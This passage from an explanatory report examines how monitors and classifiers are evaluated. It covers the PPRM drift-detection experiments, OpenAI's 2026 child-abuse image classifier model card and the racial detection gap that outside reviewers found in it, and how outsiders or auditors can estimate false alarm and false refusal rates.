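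In one experiment, a small language model answered questions that became harder after step 200. Each step supplied one human-labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. The model's average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. PPRM gave a warning at around step 500, and an earlier method that used only the human labels gave one at around step 530. In an experiment with increasingly noisy images, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. PPRM gave a warning at about step 760, and the earlier method at about step 800. A method without human labels gave no warning in that period.

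The gain is modest, since most of the delay remains, and its size depends partly on the labelling model. On the question-answering task, the average time to a warning fell from 509 steps with the weakest labelling model to 450 with GPT-4.1.

Zhang and colleagues allow a 25% chance of a wrong warning by default, and in one test they checked that wrong warnings stayed below a target of 15%. Both figures limit the chance that PPRM wrongly reports a rise in errors at any point in a whole run. They aren't comparable to a monitor's false alarm rate of one in a million, which applies to each innocent case. A company might well accept a 15% chance of one needless recalibration.

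The method would still be hard to use for a false alarm rate of one in a million, because its correction relies on labelled cases that include some errors, and a random sample of a few thousand would almost never contain a false alarm. General-purpose bounds can also require far more labelled cases than necessary when errors are rare. The paper mentions Hoeffding's inequality as one way to bound the normal error rate, though PPRM itself uses a different bound. With Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of one in a million at 95% confidence would take 1.5 trillion labelled cases. Having people read all the alarms is a much better use of their time.

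Averaging since launch also delays the warning in a long deployment. If a monitor has run for a year at one false alarm per million and then jumps to ten, the average since launch takes another 46 days to reach two. Zhang and colleagues chose this average to detect lasting deterioration, but a company that needs to react within a day would have to restart the average regularly or use the batch counts above.

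### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

OpenAI (2026) published a model card on 16 November for a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse images. A model card describes a model's training, test results and weaknesses. Unlike programs that compare images with a database of known material, the classifier can estimate whether a new image shows abuse. OpenAI gives vetted organisations free access to it.

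OpenAI compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. These were ChatGPT uploads, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that switching to the new classifier would cut the number of flagged images by 48%, with little change in the number of abusive images found. Images flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the first two results, because finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1 / 0.52, or 1.9.

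Comparing two classifiers on the same uploads works well on live traffic because reviewers need to check only the images that at least one of them flagged. The ratio of the numbers of abusive images they found equals the ratio of their detection rates, even though nobody knows how many abusive images both missed. The comparison doesn't show how high either detection rate is. If each classifier found 100 abusive images, both could have caught nearly all of the abusive images or almost none.

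False alarms must have fallen by at least 48%, since the net drop in flags consisted entirely of false alarms. The exact fall depends on the old tool's precision. If 10% of its flags were correct, then for every 100 flags it raised, false alarms fell from 90 to 42, or by 53%. If 40% were correct, they fell from 60 to 12, or by 80%. Calculating a false alarm rate from either result would also require the number of uploads.

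Two early users of the classifier got quite different results, but the results aren't directly comparable. At fal, an AI company, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At another company, invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The fal figure covers only high-confidence flags, and some of the remaining 28% may have been known material. A company may also have reasons not to ban someone after a correct flag. Finally, the two companies have different users, and therefore different base rates.

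ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) praises the card for explaining why precision on a held-out test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. A team that uses the test result to decide how many reviewers to hire could end up with far too few.

The most detailed outside assessment is Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. They describe a field that relies on a handful of opaque classifiers whose developers have been reluctant to publish evidence. They welcome the card mainly because it reveals a serious weakness in the classifier, whose main signal detected about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test. They want OpenAI to investigate the cause and demonstrate improvement. They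 add that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because their developers publish no such figures.

Live flags alone could not have revealed this gap, since a missed image raises no alarm. Measuring it requires images already known to be abusive, which OpenAI could access from past cases through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives reports of this material. The gap is in detecting abusive images, so it doesn't show whether innocent images of Black people cause more or fewer false alarms.

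The assessment is not completely independent. Co-author Camille François works with ROOST, which makes a free reviewing tool called Coop and connected it to the classifier for the launch. Still, the assessment openly criticises the classifier's results, and its central figures come from OpenAI's card.

### Who can check

Rodriguez and colleagues could assess what OpenAI published, but outsiders rarely see the traffic behind such figures. Companies have good reason to withhold it, since it consists of private conversations and, in this case, illegal images. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), human review takes place only when a classifier flags possible abuse, and only trained experts on the responsible teams have access to the information. This lets the company count false alarms, but outsiders can't check the count.

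Outsiders can run some tests. A researcher who sends 6,000 varied innocent requests and gets no refusals has evidence for a false refusal rate below one in 2,000 on requests of that kind. Showing a rate below one in a million in the same way would take 3 million requests, and they still wouldn't be real users' requests. The detection rate for abuse images is even harder for outsiders to measure. OpenAI points out that US law makes it illegal to test AI models with such material, even if it is simulated.

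Outsiders can't work out a false alarm rate from published totals. OpenAI publishes the number of reports it sends to NCMEC, but it may send several about the same user or image. The total also wouldn't normally include alarms that reviewers rejected, which an outsider would need to calculate the rate. ROOST says the card calls for shared, independent benchmarks. These would help buyers compare classifiers on the same images, but each platform would still have to measure the false alarm rate on its own traffic.

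An auditor could do better with limited access. The company would provide the number of cases, the number of alarms and a random sample of the flagged cases, chosen by the auditor. To check that the log is complete, the auditor could send in a few cases that are certain to raise an alarm and see whether they appear in it.

Retention rules limit this kind of audit. If the company deletes conversations after 30 days, an auditor who arrives after three months can still count the alarms but can't judge whether the reviewers were right. Some customers may not let the company store their conversations at all. A cautious auditor would then treat unreviewable alarms as false. If 6 of the 30 alarms on the invented service came from such customers and reviewers found 8 of the other 24 false, the day's false alarm rate was at most 14 in 10 million, or 1.4 in a million.

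Appeals also provide evidence that doesn't depend on the company's first judgment. If users successfully appealed against 4 of the 30 alarms, and those decisions were right, the false alarm rate was at least 0.4 in a million and, based on the flag rate, at most 3 in a million. There are probably many more false alarms than successful appeals, because users can't appeal against an alarm they never hear about, and many won't bother over a small penalty. With the new classifier, OpenAI introduced warnings in ChatGPT that remove the flagged conversation and pause the user's access for 24 hours. Someone whose access is paused by mistake may wait until the next day instead of appealing, particularly if an appeal means discussing a suspicion of child abuse with a stranger.
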